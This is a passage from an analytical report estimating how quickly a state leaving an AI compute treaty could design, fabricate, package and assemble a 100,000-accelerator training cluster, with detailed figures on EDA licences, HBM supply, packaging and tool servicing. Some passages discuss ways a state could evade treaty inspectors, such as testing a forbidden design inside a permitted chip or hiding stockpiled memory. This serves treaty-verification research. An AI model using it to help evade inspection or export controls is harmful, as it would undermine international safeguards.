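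Chinese engineers could keep working with software already installed on their companies' own computers, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains, but the vendors could not supply updates, patches or other services. By mid-June Synopsys had resumed sales of some hardware and IP blocks but was still withholding its main design tools. On 2 July, after trade talks between the two governments, it announced that the department had lifted the restriction, according to Caixin Global (2025).

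The cut-off lasted 34 days for Synopsys. If the expiry dates of its one-year keys are spread evenly over the year, fewer than one in ten would have needed renewal in that time, so the episode shows little about what a long cut-off would do. If vendors stopped renewing keys, half would expire within six months and all within a year. The Chinese report relayed by TrendForce says customers keep using the tools after their contracts end, but does not make clear how they would do so without new keys.

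Licence keys for design software would probably not stop a withdrawing state for long. Its programmers could try to defeat the licence check, and the government could protect companies that used the altered software. Losing updates would slow the development of a new process more than the design of another chip for an old one. SMIC's customers have designed 7 nm chips for years, so their installed tools should already handle that process well enough.

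China can also retaliate. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* describes the end of the EDA restriction as part of a deal over rare-earth materials. Other governments could not count on keeping an EDA ban in place after a withdrawal if China cut off their rare-earth supplies.

### Chinese design software

China's own design tools are useful but incomplete, with gaps in steps that are central to designing an accelerator. In 2026 Tom's Hardware judged that Chinese companies had made progress in analogue design and in checking finished layouts, but none had a full digital design flow that could compete with those of Western companies on advanced processes. Empyrean Technology, the leading Chinese supplier, was still buying other companies in November to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation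 (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*).

Huawei has tried to get round the problem by joining tools from several companies. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that in the same month Huawei presented a chain of Chinese tools that it had tested on an actual chip project. One supplier, Phlexing, contributed software that calculates how signals travel through the wires and whether every part of the chip gets enough power. Phlexing's chairman called the chain the industry's first successful integration of this kind, but he has a product to sell. TechNode names neither the chip nor its process, and a working chain would be much less impressive for a simple controller chip than for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors.

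Qiyunfang, another supplier with ties to Huawei, claimed in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers used its tools. According to Xataka, nobody has independently verified that number. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show what those engineers design.

Chinese design tools could probably already handle a modest revision of an existing accelerator, with older Western software filling the gaps. A new accelerator designed entirely with Chinese tools would probably arrive later and run slower than the same chip designed with Synopsys or Cadence software. A state in a hurry might accept the slower chip, but it would be less willing to accept the delay and the greater chance that a missed error would ruin the first chips manufactured.

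### Can AI shorten the work?

AI tools have started to do parts of the engineers' job. OpenAI credits AI with shortening the design, measurement and verification cycles on Jalapeño, though it has not shown how long the chip would have taken without AI. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, says AI agents have cut one optimisation and simulation task from about four weeks to one, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Китай вкара ИИ агенти в проектирането на чипове*.

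A gain like Liu's has a smaller effect on the whole schedule. If the tasks it affects took a quarter of the design time, making them four times faster would shorten the total by less than a fifth. To cut the design time from two or three years to one, AI would have to speed up most of the steps, especially verification.

Ravi Subramanian, chief product management officer of Synopsys, said in autumn 2026 that chipmakers will have to fit a full design flow into less than a year (IT之家, *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计*, 2026). Synopsys had just agreed with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, a model that will itself operate chip design software (Uko, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, 2026). Subramanian also said that Synopsys was exploring similar tools for China with Chinese AI laboratories.

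All these claims come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and none covers a complete accelerator designed in China. But they suggest that chip design is getting faster, which would weaken a treaty that relies on design time. Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, a state could keep using today's models to design its chips. It looks plausible that within a few years, a state starting from nothing could design a chip in one year.

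### Where the state starts

China would start with an accelerator in production, or very close to it. Huawei has published plans for a series of Ascend chips through 2028. Huawei's engineers will normally be designing the next chip while the current one is in the fab, so China is unlikely to have no design at all.

A finished design that no fab has made is less useful, because it saves the one to three years of design work but may still need a correction. To reduce the delay, the state could start thousands of production wafers before test results arrive and hold most of them before the wiring stage. If the tests found a fault in the wiring, it could save the held wafers with new masks, but it would have to scrap them if the fault was in the transistors.

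The estimates below cover only the delay that design adds before the fab can start wafers that lead to usable accelerators.

| What the state has when it leaves | Design work still to do | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| An accelerator in production at its own fab | None | None |
| A finished design for its own fab, never made | Corrections after first silicon | 0 to 6 months |
| A finished design for another fab | New layout and interfaces, then corrections | 6 months to 2 years |
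| No design | Everything | 1 to 3 years, plus corrections |

These delays lengthen t₁, the wait for the first accelerators, in the earlier expression for breakout time. A design with poor yield would also lower monthly output.

### Preparing on paper

A sensible state would probably have a chip design ready before leaving the treaty. Its engineers can complete everything up to tape-out while it is still a member and its companies can still buy foreign software and support. This would not violate the treaty unless the treaty restricted design work.

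The objection is largely right. If a state has a serious chip industry, design time after withdrawal should add little to estimates of warning time. Design time is still an obstacle for a state that withdraws suddenly, perhaps after a change of government, or that has few experienced designers.

A state can't fully prepare a chip on paper, because simulation cannot replace testing the first manufactured chips. If its only advanced fab is under inspection, the state would have to make a forbidden chip there in view of the inspectors. Foreign fabs are a poor alternative. Under an American rule that took effect in November 2026, chipmakers anywhere need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But Huawei obtained TSMC dies through other companies, which suggests that such rules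 can be evaded.

The state could also lawfully test most of the design by putting the same arithmetic units, memory interface and links into a chip that the treaty allows, such as an accelerator with a built-in limit on training. After withdrawal, it would only have to change the part that enforces the limit. Inspectors who compared only the finished products might not notice how similar the two designs were.

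A stored design also becomes outdated. The fab may adjust its process, the HBM that the chip needs may go out of production, and the engineers who understand the layout may leave. To keep the option open for ten years, a state would have to renew the design every few years, which means keeping a skilled team together for a product it never sells. If the state already makes permitted accelerators, the commercial designers of those chips do this work as part of their ordinary jobs.

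### Software for a new chip

An accelerator that passes every electrical test still can't train a model without software. It needs a driver so that the server can control it, a compiler that turns a model into instructions for it, and libraries of fast routines for the arithmetic that models use most. Training also requires software that moves data among thousands of accelerators and restarts the run when some fail. Programmers can do much of this work while the chip is in the fab, but the last faults tend to appear only on a large cluster.

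Huawei has had years to work on its software, but its chips still cause problems. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. The Ascend 910C's specifications are close to the H100's, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 percent as well. At that rate, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 167,000 Ascend 910Cs.

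A state with a completely new accelerator would start at a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues observe that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, though they consider OpenAI's Jalapeño an exception. OpenAI designed it so that AI could program it, which may become a common shortcut. But Jalapeño runs models that are already trained, and training one across a whole cluster demands more of the software. A withdrawing state would do better to keep an older Ascend that its laboratories already know how to use than to wait for a faster chip that nobody has trained a model on.

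## How long from the first wafers to a working training cluster?

A state with a finished chip design must still make masks, print processors, package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make accelerators, and connect the accelerators into a training cluster. If its fab has been making phone chips, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would probably take between ten and nineteen months. A fab that already makes AI chips could supply the same cluster in about four months. Both estimates assume plenty of HBM, which China does not currently have.

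Chipmakers seldom publish how long each stage takes, so the durations below are estimates based on common industry practice unless a source is named.

### Masks and test wafers

After tape-out, a mask shop draws the pattern for each layer on a coated quartz plate with electron beams. A plate for one of the finest layers can take most of a day to draw, and technicians must then inspect it and repair any defects. A 7 nm chip made without EUV may need about 100 masks, because each extra exposure in multiple patterning usually needs its own mask. A shop with several drawing machines might finish the set in six to twelve weeks.

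The fab can start wafers long before the mask shop has delivered the full set of masks. It uses the masks in order, from the transistors to the thickest wires, so it needs only the first few to begin. The shop can deliver the rest while the wafers move through the fab. Waiting for masks would then delay the first wafers by only two to four weeks.

A phone-chip line also needs requalification. Even a rushed test wafer takes about two months, so two rounds of testing would take about four. The fab could save this time if it risked starting production wafers before the results arrive, as it could with an untested design.

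### Why a wafer takes months

At its theoretical top speed, an immersion scanner exposes a wafer in about 13 seconds, so 100 exposures take about 22 minutes. The wafer spends most of its three to five months in the fab going through other steps or waiting. After each exposure, machines etch the wafer, add or polish material, clean it and measure the result. Wafers travel in boxes of about 25, so each one waits while a machine works on the others, and the whole box then waits for the next machine to become free.

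Fabs estimate the cycle time with a simple rule:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

A common planning figure is 1 to 1.5 days per layer. At 100 layers, that gives 100 to 150 days.

Multiple patterning lengthens the cycle because it adds layers. By Fedasiuk and Torres's figures, double or quadruple patterning on about a dozen layers requires 12 to 36 extra passes, which would add 12 to 54 days.

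A fab can shorten the wait by taking in fewer wafers. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait for a machine is proportional to

u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 93.7 percent, SMIC's utilisation in the second quarter of 2026, the ratio is about 15. At 80 percent it is 4, so the wait falls by almost three quarters. A real fab has hundreds of machines, and SMIC's figure is an average across all its fabs, so this is only a rough guide. But a government in a hurry might accept fewer chips overall in order to get the first ones sooner. The fab could also send AI wafers to the front of every queue, though this stops working once most of the wafers are urgent.

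### Memory, packaging and testing

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can take longer to make than the processors. A memory fab first makes wafers of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Other machines then etch thousands of tiny vertical holes through each die, fill them with copper, grind the wafer until it is thinner than a hair, and stack eight or twelve dies on top of one another. Going from bare silicon to a tested stack takes perhaps five to seven months. If a state started both kinds of wafer on the same day, finished processors might have to wait for memory.

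One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so if each layer works with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. About two thirds of eight-layer stacks work when 95 percent of layers do, but only 27 percent work when the layer yield falls to 85 percent.

Packaging cannot begin until both the processors and the memory (HBM) are ready. AI accelerators usually use 2.5D packaging, which places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains only wiring. A fab with older tools can make the interposers in advance because their wires are much coarser than a processor's. Joining the parts takes one to two months, and testing takes another one to four weeks.

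### Which stages can overlap?

The processors, the memory, the interposers and the data centre can all progress at the same time. The time to the first accelerators therefore depends on the slowest of the branches that lead to packaging:

t₁ = max(P, M, K) + S

P is the time for the processors, including masks, requalification and the wafer cycle. M is the time for the memory. K is the time to prepare the packaging line and make the interposers. S is the time for packaging and testing, which come afterwards in series.

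The earlier expression for the time to a working cluster gains one more term:

T = t₁ + N / r + I

N and r now count accelerators instead of H100-equivalents, and I is the time it takes to install the last accelerators and get the whole cluster working. The data centre has to be ready when the first accelerators arrive, or it becomes the slowest branch.

| Stage | Estimated time | What can happen at the same time |
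|---|---|---|
| First masks | 2 to 4 weeks | HBM, interposers, data centre |
| Requalification of a phone-chip line | 2 to 4 months | HBM, interposers, data centre |
| Wafer cycle | 3 to 5 months | Remaining masks, HBM, interposers, data centre |
| HBM, from bare wafer to tested stack | 5 to 7 months | Everything before packaging |
| Packaging | 1 to 2 months | Later wafers, server parts |
| Testing | 1 to 4 weeks | Packaging of later batches |
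| Installation of the last accelerators | 2 to 4 weeks | Debugging of the racks already installed |
| Debugging of the whole cluster | 2 weeks to 3 months | Software work |

### A worked example

Suppose a state wants 100,000 accelerators, each with two processor dies. Its fab starts 5,000 wafers a month, with 70 dies on each. Of the dies, 40 percent work, and of the finished packages, 70 percent work. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real fab. The monthly output is

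r = 5,000 × 70 × 0.40 ÷ 2 × 0.70 = 49,000 accelerators

so the cluster needs about two months of production once the first wafers emerge.

The preparation takes much longer than that. If the first masks take one month, requalification two and the wafer cycle four, the first processors appear after seven months. Packaging and testing add two months, bringing t₁ to nine. With two months of production and two more for installation and debugging, the cluster is ready after 13 months. The ranges in the table give a total of about 10 to 19 months.

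A fab that already makes AI chips can skip most of this, because it has wafers at every stage of production. If it starts 5,000 wafers each month and each takes four months to finish, 20,000 are in progress at any time. At the yields in the example, those wafers would become 196,000 accelerators, almost twice what the cluster needs. If the packaging line is also full, finished accelerators come off it from the day the inspectors leave, and the cluster needs two months of output plus two months of installation and debugging.

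If yields fell so that only one die in five worked, output would halve, and the cluster would take about two months longer. If the accelerators were no better than the Ascend 910C, the state would need 167,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s, which is about three and a half months of output. For a state that starts with a phone-chip line, the nine months before the first accelerators affect the schedule more than low yields or weaker chips.

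A shortage of memory could make this estimate too short. Each accelerator uses eight memory stacks, so 100,000 working accelerators contain 800,000. But three in ten packages fail, and when one does, its memory usually can't be reused, so the state needs about 1.14 million stacks. It would need 560,000 a month to match the fab's output.

### How much HBM does China have?

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China had procured 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung. Seven million came in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. That is six times what the cluster in the example needs. But Patel and colleagues expected Chinese companies to use up the foreign stacks by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026.

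CXMT's actual production looks weaker than that. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent type, around the end of the year. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people, put the usable share of CXMT's output at only 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In the simple model of an eight-layer stack, CXMT's figure would mean roughly 85 percent of layers work. Raising that to 95 percent would more than double its usable output without new machines. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

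Huawei nevertheless sells accelerators with HBM. It says it designed the memory itself but does not say who makes it. Some of the supply in China is probably foreign. Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the grey market, where HBM costs several times the normal price, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei raised the price of its newest accelerator by 20 to 50 percent in two months, which suggests even the grey market cannot meet demand.

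Public estimates of China's HBM supply differ several-fold, partly because they measure different things. The 13 million stacks are a total over several years, while the two million are one year's forecast output. Another of Patel and colleagues' figures, tens of millions of stacks, is what China could make if it had the equipment to convert less than half of its DRAM wafers to HBM. Estimates also depend on whether the analyst counts older types of HBM and unofficial imports.

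It can be unclear what unit a plant's capacity is reported in. Tom's Hardware reports that a new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due to open around the end of 2026 with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. The plant would need 38 months to supply the cluster in the example if a unit is a finished stack, but a little over two months if it is a wafer. The second figure assumes that a wafer holds about 550 memory dies, a stack uses eight of them and a quarter of the stacks work. Inspectors would need to know which unit is meant before they could estimate China's breakout time.

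Analysts often infer the memory supply from the number of finished accelerators, but they disagree almost as widely about that number. McGuire cites an American government estimate that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei alone to ship 805,000. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues gave a similar range for 2026, when they expected the foreign memory to be gone.

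### The example with scarce memory

If the state gets two million memory stacks a year, the amount Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT, it will have enough for about 14,600 accelerators a month after packaging losses. The cluster would then need nearly seven months of memory production.

This doesn't necessarily delay the cluster by five months, because memory can pile up while the processors are still in the fab. A more exact version of the formula follows each component separately:

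T = max(tₖ + N / rₖ) + S + I

Here tₖ is the time until the first usable components of type k arrive, and rₖ is the number of accelerators that a month's supply of them can equip. The maximum is the time for the component type that is completed last.

With a phone-chip line, the last processors are finished after nine months. If the memory line is already running on the day of the decision, it finishes its share after seven months, so the shortage causes no delay. If the state has to start the memory from bare wafers, the first stacks are finished after about six months and the last after 13, and the cluster is ready after 17 months instead of 13.

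If the state has stored about 286,000 working processor dies, enough for the cluster after packaging losses, it can begin packaging as soon as it has memory. The table is based on a packaging line that can start 70,000 accelerators a month, which matches the fab's output in the example.

| Estimated months to a cluster of 100,000 | Plenty of HBM in stock | Two million stacks a year, line already running | Two million stacks a year, starting from bare wafers |
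|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-chip line with a finished design | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| All processor dies already stored | 6 | 11 | 17 |

Stored dies save seven months if memory is plentiful, but no time if the state has to start making memory. Scarce memory would also delay a state whose fab already makes AI chips, because its processors would be ready immediately and have to wait for memory. It would need about nine months to get a working cluster instead of four.

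A state that planned ahead would therefore stockpile HBM as well as dies. The 1.14 million stacks would be easy to hide because they would fit in a delivery van, even in protective trays.

### Could the state make more memory?

CXMT has enough DRAM wafers. On the assumptions used for the Shanghai plant, 1.14 million working stacks would take about 66,500, and CXMT's three fabs can make around 300,000 a month. CXMT is short of the machines that etch the vertical holes and bond the layers, and of the skill to use them with few losses. Patel and colleagues think restrictions on the newest bonding machines will not stop CXMT, because it can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. They consider the equipment for the vertical holes more important, and in 2025 CXMT could still buy it from Japan.

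It is hard to say how quickly a memory maker can convert its lines, but Samsung's plant in Xi'an offers one comparison. *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on South Korean reports, says Samsung plans to convert older lines there and raise the plant's output from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year. Those lines make NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and Samsung already knows the new process and can buy any machine it needs. CXMT is still learning to make HBM and would lose its foreign suppliers after a withdrawal, so it would probably need more than a year for a similar increase.

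The state could also stretch its supply of memory dies by building shorter HBM stacks, which use fewer dies and fail less often. According to Tom's Hardware, SK Hynix has described lowering the stack as a way to get more stacks while demand exceeds supply. With shorter stacks, each accelerator would hold less of the model, so engineers would have to spread the model over more accelerators, and training would run less efficiently. Ordinary memory can be good enough for running a finished model, but accelerators built for training still need HBM.

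### Packaging

China's packaging capacity is even more concentrated than its advanced logic production. SJ Semiconductor is the only company in mainland China that mass-produces 2.5D packages with silicon interposers, according to United Daily News' *先進封測擴產引過剩疑慮* (2026), and it is the main packager of Huawei's Ascend chips. It has about 8 percent of the world market.

There is no public figure for how many accelerators SJ Semiconductor can package, but Huawei's shipments give a rough idea. If Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025, Chinese lines finished about 67,000 a month, more than the 49,000 in the example. If it shipped 200,000, the American figure, they finished fewer than 17,000 a month, and 100,000 accelerators would take them six months. The memory shortage may also have left some of the lines' capacity unused.

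*JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) argued in June that the bottleneck in Chinese AI chips was shifting to advanced packaging and testing. Demand for these services exceeds supply, but SJ Semiconductor's revenue from packages that combine several dies grew by less than 3 percent in the first half of 2026. Such slow growth could mean either that the company's lines were full or that its customers lacked memory. The reports of memory shortages and rising prices make HBM the more likely limit for now.

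Packaging could become the limit if the memory shortage eased, and the state could not add capacity quickly because new packaging plants take two to three years to build. Much of the capacity Chinese companies have planned will arrive around 2028, so a breakout in 2027 would have to use roughly the lines that exist today. The state could help most by raising the packaging yield, since each failure wastes two good processors and eight stacks of memory. At a yield of 90 percent instead of 70, the cluster in the example would need about 890,000 stacks instead of 1.14 million.

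### Assembling and debugging the cluster

Technicians can begin assembling servers as soon as the first accelerators pass their tests. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, so 100,000 would fill about 260 systems. Each system also needs ordinary processors and network switches. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes many of the chips for these parts for Huawei, which orders them through shell companies and seems to be stockpiling the network equipment. Without a stockpile, the state would have to make the chips at SMIC, using capacity it wanted for accelerators.

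A new system may need months of testing even after its chips work. In early December 2026, *DeepSeek считает юани*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru, reported that Huawei was still testing the large training systems built around its new Ascend 950DT and expected to ship them in quantity around the end of the year or in early 2027. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but the sequence is plausible.

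To debug a cluster, technicians usually test each server under full load, check every network link, run small training jobs on single racks, and then join more racks together. During training, the accelerators exchange results after every step, so one slow chip or bad cable can hold up the whole cluster. A chip that makes occasional arithmetic errors is worse, because it can spoil the model without stopping the run.

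The number of failures grows with the number of accelerators. If each accelerator failed once in ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. If engineers lost ten minutes of work each time, the cluster would waste almost a fifth of its time. New hardware tends to fail more often. At five times the failure rate, a failure would come every ten or eleven minutes, and the cluster would make almost no progress until the engineers had replaced the weakest parts or found a faster way to restart.

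Chinese companies have some experience with large clusters of domestic chips. Meituan, a food delivery and technology company, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. One to three months seems reasonable for debugging a cluster twice that size if the chip is familiar, but a completely new accelerator could take longer.

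### Would power and buildings be ready?

China would probably have the power and data centres for such a cluster. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so 100,000 would need 100 MW. Chinese accelerators use more power for the same work, but even at three times the consumption, the cluster would need only 300 MW. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia alone had about 12,500 MW of data centres running or planned in June 2026, according to 許 in *DeepSeek將在內蒙古打造AI大數據中心 部署16萬片華為最先進晶片*. It is unclear how much of this was already running.

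DeepSeek is planning a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, which offers a useful check on the worked example. The site and the money appear to be in place, and the chips are expected to come online in batches from 2027. The delay comes from Huawei. Outlook Business, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that shortages of memory and other parts could hold production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and that the order could take more than a year to fill. Huawei also has other customers, so a government that gave DeepSeek every chip could finish the cluster sooner. But 49,000 accelerators a month is more than Huawei can make of this model today.

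Data centre construction time matters most in the fastest breakouts. Finke reports that the quickest data centre took four months to build. At that pace, a state with a phone-chip line could finish building well before its first accelerators arrived. A state whose fab already made AI chips would need somewhere to put them almost at once. It could clear out a data centre it had registered under the treaty, where the power, cooling and network links already worked.

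## How long would the tools run without their makers?

The schedules so far assume that every tool in the fab works until the last wafer is finished. Many of those tools depend on engineers and parts from ASML and a few American and Japanese companies, which would probably leave soon after the state withdrew from the treaty. Their departure is unlikely to stop a large fab before it has printed enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, but it would do more to limit production for a much larger cluster or a second one.

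### What servicing consists of

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and help adjusting the process, whether done in the fab or remotely. Much of this work is done daily. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, says that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to maintain their machines and swap parts.

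In an immersion DUV tool, the light source probably wears out fastest. It is an excimer laser, which makes 193 nm light by sending electrical pulses through a mixture of gases. The gases need regular replacement, and the pulses erode the electrodes in the chamber that holds them. As a rough industry figure, a chamber lasts tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires 6,000 times a second for half of each day produces about 95 billion pulses a year, so a busy scanner would need at least one new chamber every year. The main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

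The rest of the scanner ages more slowly. The lenses change slightly as they absorb light, and the table that holds the wafer wears down and picks up particles. Engineers correct for these changes by printing test patterns, measuring where the lines landed and adjusting the lenses, the moving stages and the software that controls them.

EUV tools need more care, which matters for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and some of the tin ends up on the mirror that collects the light. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 700,000 parts in one machine, including those inside its subsystems. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs. Each trains for close to a year before working unsupervised,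 and part of the skill is hard to write down. One engineer found, by touch, a slight warp in a cooling hose that would have stopped the machine if it had burst.

Etching and deposition tools are simpler to maintain but use up parts faster. An etching tool removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas, which also wears away the inside of the tool. Technicians regularly replace the rings around the wafer, the chamber linings and the plates that spread the gas. They also maintain the vacuum pumps, the electrostatic chuck that holds the wafer in place by electrical attraction, and the generators that power the plasma.

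The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised version of the MATCH Act, directs officials to consider electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, and certain plasma power generators, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. This suggests that they are among the hardest of these parts to replace.

A fab can also run out of materials while its machines still work. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, comes mostly from Japanese companies and usually keeps for about six months to a year. Gilli and colleagues note that a fab must test a new EUV resist with the scanner and the steps around it before using it in volume. Resists for immersion tools need the same testing, so a state that stockpiled resist would still need a tested replacement in the second year.

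### Sudden failures and slow drift

A dead laser, a failed pump or a broken stage motor stops a tool at once. The fab's staff know what is wrong, and the tool runs again once they install a working part. Drift is harder to manage because the tool keeps printing while its overlay, the alignment between layers, gets a little worse with each layer.

At 7 nm, layers may have to line up within about 2.5 nm. If the alignment errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, and a die works only when each of its 12 most demanding layers is within that limit, about 98 percent of dies would work. If poor calibration raised the standard deviation to 1.2 nm, only 63 percent would. These figures are invented and treat the errors on each layer as independent, but they show how a change of less than half a nanometre could ruin about a third of a fab's good dies.

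Fabs can gain accuracy by working more slowly. Hardwareluxx's *Warum ein ASML-Serviceverbot China helfen könnte*, a German summary of an article on lithography controls, says that extra measurements improve alignment but slow production, and that a fab can strip and reprint a badly exposed layer. It adds that a scanner aligns better with its own earlier layers than with those printed by a different maker's machine. A fab with drifting scanners could therefore use the same scanner for all of a wafer's critical layers. Wafers would wait longer, but the fab could put off some of the work of matching its machines.

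When a vendor leaves, the fab's output could fall because fewer tools work and because the remaining ones run more slowly or produce fewer good dies. Forecasters often don't say which of these effects they mean.

### The one-year claim

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected foreign tools in China's advanced fabs to stop working within a year of losing service, but it doesn't name the experts or give their calculations. It argues that advanced tools need constant attention and a steady supply of parts, so a fab without the makers' engineers would lose its machines one after another and be unable to restart them.

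IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a milder estimate, that yields in Chinese fabs would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It also gives no basis for the figure. The difference between the two claims matters a lot for a breakout, because a fab with deteriorating yields can still supply a cluster.

Gilli and colleagues give a better reason to expect trouble, although they write about whether China could copy an EUV machine. Parts that work well separately can disturb each other through heat, vibration or contamination. ASML and its suppliers have learned over decades how to prevent this, and no single engineer knows everything they have learned. A copied part with the right dimensions might therefore still make a scanner less accurate. Gilli and colleagues add that China has so far failed to match even the immersion machines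 of the late 2000s.

But maintaining a machine is easier than building one. ASML has already made the parts of an installed scanner work together, so a repair crew needs to replace only what fails. Some parts also matter much less to accuracy than others, so a substitute cooling pump is more likely to work than a substitute lens.

The most detailed objection to a service ban comes from the pseudonymous Lithos Graphein, whose article Hardwareluxx summarised. *Lithography*, an earlier piece under the name Lithos Graphien, describes its writer as having decades of experience in the industry. Graphein argues that production would not stop at once, because Chinese fabs already have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of parts. Local companies could then hire ASML's engineers and use data from the running machines to find faults and improve their own tools. In Hindustan Times' *Not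 all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Graphein says Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese maker of immersion tools, would probably take over the scanners.

ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese fabs would not come to a sudden halt if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Both companies recruit many of their service engineers in China, and these people would still live there afterwards. Subcontractors also do some of the work, although some specialised repairs need engineers whom ASML sends from abroad. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a greater difficulty than labour, but a fab could turn to Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese maker of excimer lasers, or to unauthorised suppliers that have obtained a design.

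The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Graphein mostly describes what China would learn over several years. A country could lose many scanners in the first year and still end up with a stronger lithography industry in the fifth. Even Hardwareluxx, which finds the argument plausible, says it is unclear how long Chinese companies could run the machines without ASML. A breakout would depend first on how many good parts are already in the country.

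### Fujian Jinhua after 2018

Jinhua looks at first like the best support for the one-year claim. The state-backed company was preparing to make DRAM in Fujian province when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in October 2018. The American memory maker Micron had accused it of using stolen designs. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work.

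According to press reports, the plant stopped trial production in early 2019 as its supplies ran out. It didn't become a significant memory maker afterward, even though an American court acquitted it of the theft charges in 2024.

Jinhua failed within months because many of its tools still needed setting up, it had no stable process of its own, and it had lost the partner that was supposed to provide one. The tools were new, so wear was not the cause. A withdrawing state that planned to unpack stored scanners and build a new line should expect similar trouble. A fab that has made 7 nm chips for years would start from a much stronger position.

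### YMTC and SMIC after October 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred American companies and citizens from supporting China's advanced fabs without a licence. Engineers from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, left the affected sites within days. These companies supply much of the world's etching, deposition and measuring equipment.

The US put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, on its Entity List in December 2022. YMTC reportedly cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept its existing fab running and sold 232-layer flash memory, which was among the most advanced in the world at the time. By early 2025 it had a newer generation on the market. SMIC also kept producing chips. In August 2023, ten months after the controls began, Huawei started selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC,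 and SMIC's advanced production has grown since.

Neither company could have done this if etching and measuring tools became useless within a year of their makers' departure, so the cases count against the one-year claim for American tools. They also support the idea that local engineers can take over much of the work and that a fab can replace some of the tools. The broker Bernstein, cited in Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's toolmaking market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

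The test was much weaker for lithography, because ASML stayed. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in 2024 that ASML could still service the restricted scanners as long as it used no American content. Tokyo Electron also stayed. American parts may also have kept reaching advanced fabs through gaps in servicing controls that the House Select Committee found. Neither SMIC nor YMTC has had to operate without any foreign suppliers.

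### Russian fabs since 2022

Russian fabs have come closer to a complete cut-off. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of chipmaking equipment to Russia, and the main toolmakers stopped serving customers there. Mikron, the largest Russian chipmaker, still kept producing chips for uses such as bank cards and transport tickets. The wider industry suffered more, because companies that had designed processors for TSMC to make lost access to it and no domestic fab could replace it.

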